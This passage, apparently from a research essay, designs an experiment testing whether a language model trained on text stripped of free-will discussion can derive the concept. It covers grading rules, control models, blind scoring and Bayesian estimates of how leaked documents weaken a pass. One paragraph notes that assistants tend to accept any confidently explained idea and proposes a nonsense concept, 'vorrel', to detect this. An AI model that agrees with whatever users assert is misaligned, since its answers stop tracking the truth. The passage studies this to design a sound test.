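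An answer shouldn't lose marks for taking a side. For example, a model might give the compatibilist answer that the envelope changes nothing, because Daniel would still have got home if he had decided to go. That should get full credit because it addresses the worry, but saying that the envelope changes nothing without giving a reason should get no credit.

Some sensible answers will not fit the concept of free will. A model might explain the shouting only as a way to get Daniel home earlier next time, which leaves out the idea that he had open alternatives. The graders should record such answers separately and publish them, because a model that had found a different or better concept would otherwise look wrong.

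### Controls

Like talkie, the filtered model needs a twin for comparison, here one trained on unfiltered text. If neither model can discuss the envelope sensibly, the models are too small or the question is bad.

The twin could also show how much a model's performance depends on having the words. Zhao and colleagues took four models that had not unlearned anything and prevented them from writing the names of algorithms, and the models' success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. If the twin does much worse when it can't write "free will" or "determinism", the filtered model's difficulty may come partly from lacking those words.

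Researchers should train another model after removing a similar amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as natural selection. This model should still explain free will about as well as the twin. If it doesn't, removing that much text has probably damaged its reasoning or writing in general.

Assistants tend to agree with people, so a model may accept any idea that somebody explains confidently. To test for this, the examiner could also explain an invented concept that makes no sense. For example, the examiner could say that an action has "vorrel" if it was over before it began, and that only actions with vorrel deserve thanks. A model that accepts vorrel as readily as free will hasn't shown that it recognises either. Marosi and Antal's scrambled rule served a similar purpose in chess, but a model could learn that rule, whereas the right response to vorrel is to object.

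The graders should see answers from all the models in random order, after the phrase "free will" has been replaced with a neutral label wherever it appears. Otherwise, the twin's answers would be easy to spot. The scoring rules, prompts and pass mark should all be public before training starts, so that no one is tempted to count a vague remark about "paths" as evidence that a model has formed the concept.

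### How much a pass would be worth

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the model can derive the concept, and that it would pass half the time if it could. Suppose also that a model that can't derive the concept has a 5% chance of passing anyway, through luck or generous grading. After a pass, the probability that the model can derive it is

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

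Now suppose that leaked documents raise the 5% to 30%. The same pass gives

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.10 / 0.34 ≈ 29%

| Chance that an incapable model passes | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 12% |
| 30% | 29% | 15% |

All these figures are invented, but they show why the filter is worth spending so much on. With the larger leak, the model probably can't derive the concept even if it gives a brilliant answer.

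Researchers could estimate the effect of leaks by creating them on purpose. They could train several small models on the filtered text and put back 100 documents on free will for one, 1,000 for another and 10,000 for a third. If 1,000 documents barely change the scores, a leak of that size probably doesn't explain why a model passed the test. Small models may be a useful guide, because Marosi and Antal measured how much withholding examples delayed various skills in models with up to 1 billion weights, and used the results to predict fairly accurately the delays in a model with 7 billion. But Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn from a few examples that slip through, so a leak that doesn't affect a small model could still help a large one.

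A pass would count as derivation whether the model got the idea from stories or from its own planning.

### What a failure would show

A failure would be most informative if everything else worked. Suppose the twin passes, and so does the model that never read about natural selection. Suppose also that the filtered model sees nothing puzzling in the everyday cases or the envelope, but objects to vorrel and applies free will well to new cases once somebody explains the concept. This would be good evidence that the filtered model could use the concept but didn't find it with the help it had.

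If the model still failed after the full explanation, the filter would be the more likely problem, because it might have removed so much ordinary language that the model couldn't follow the explanation. If the twin failed too, the experiment would need a larger model to test whether a model can derive free will by itself.

Even the most informative failure wouldn't show that language models in general can't derive the concept. In the worked example, the probability that this model can derive free will falls only from 20% to about 12% after such a failure, because a model that can derive it would still fail half the time. Four independent failures would lower the probability to about 2%. But models trained on the same filtered text wouldn't fail independently, since they could all be missing the same clue.
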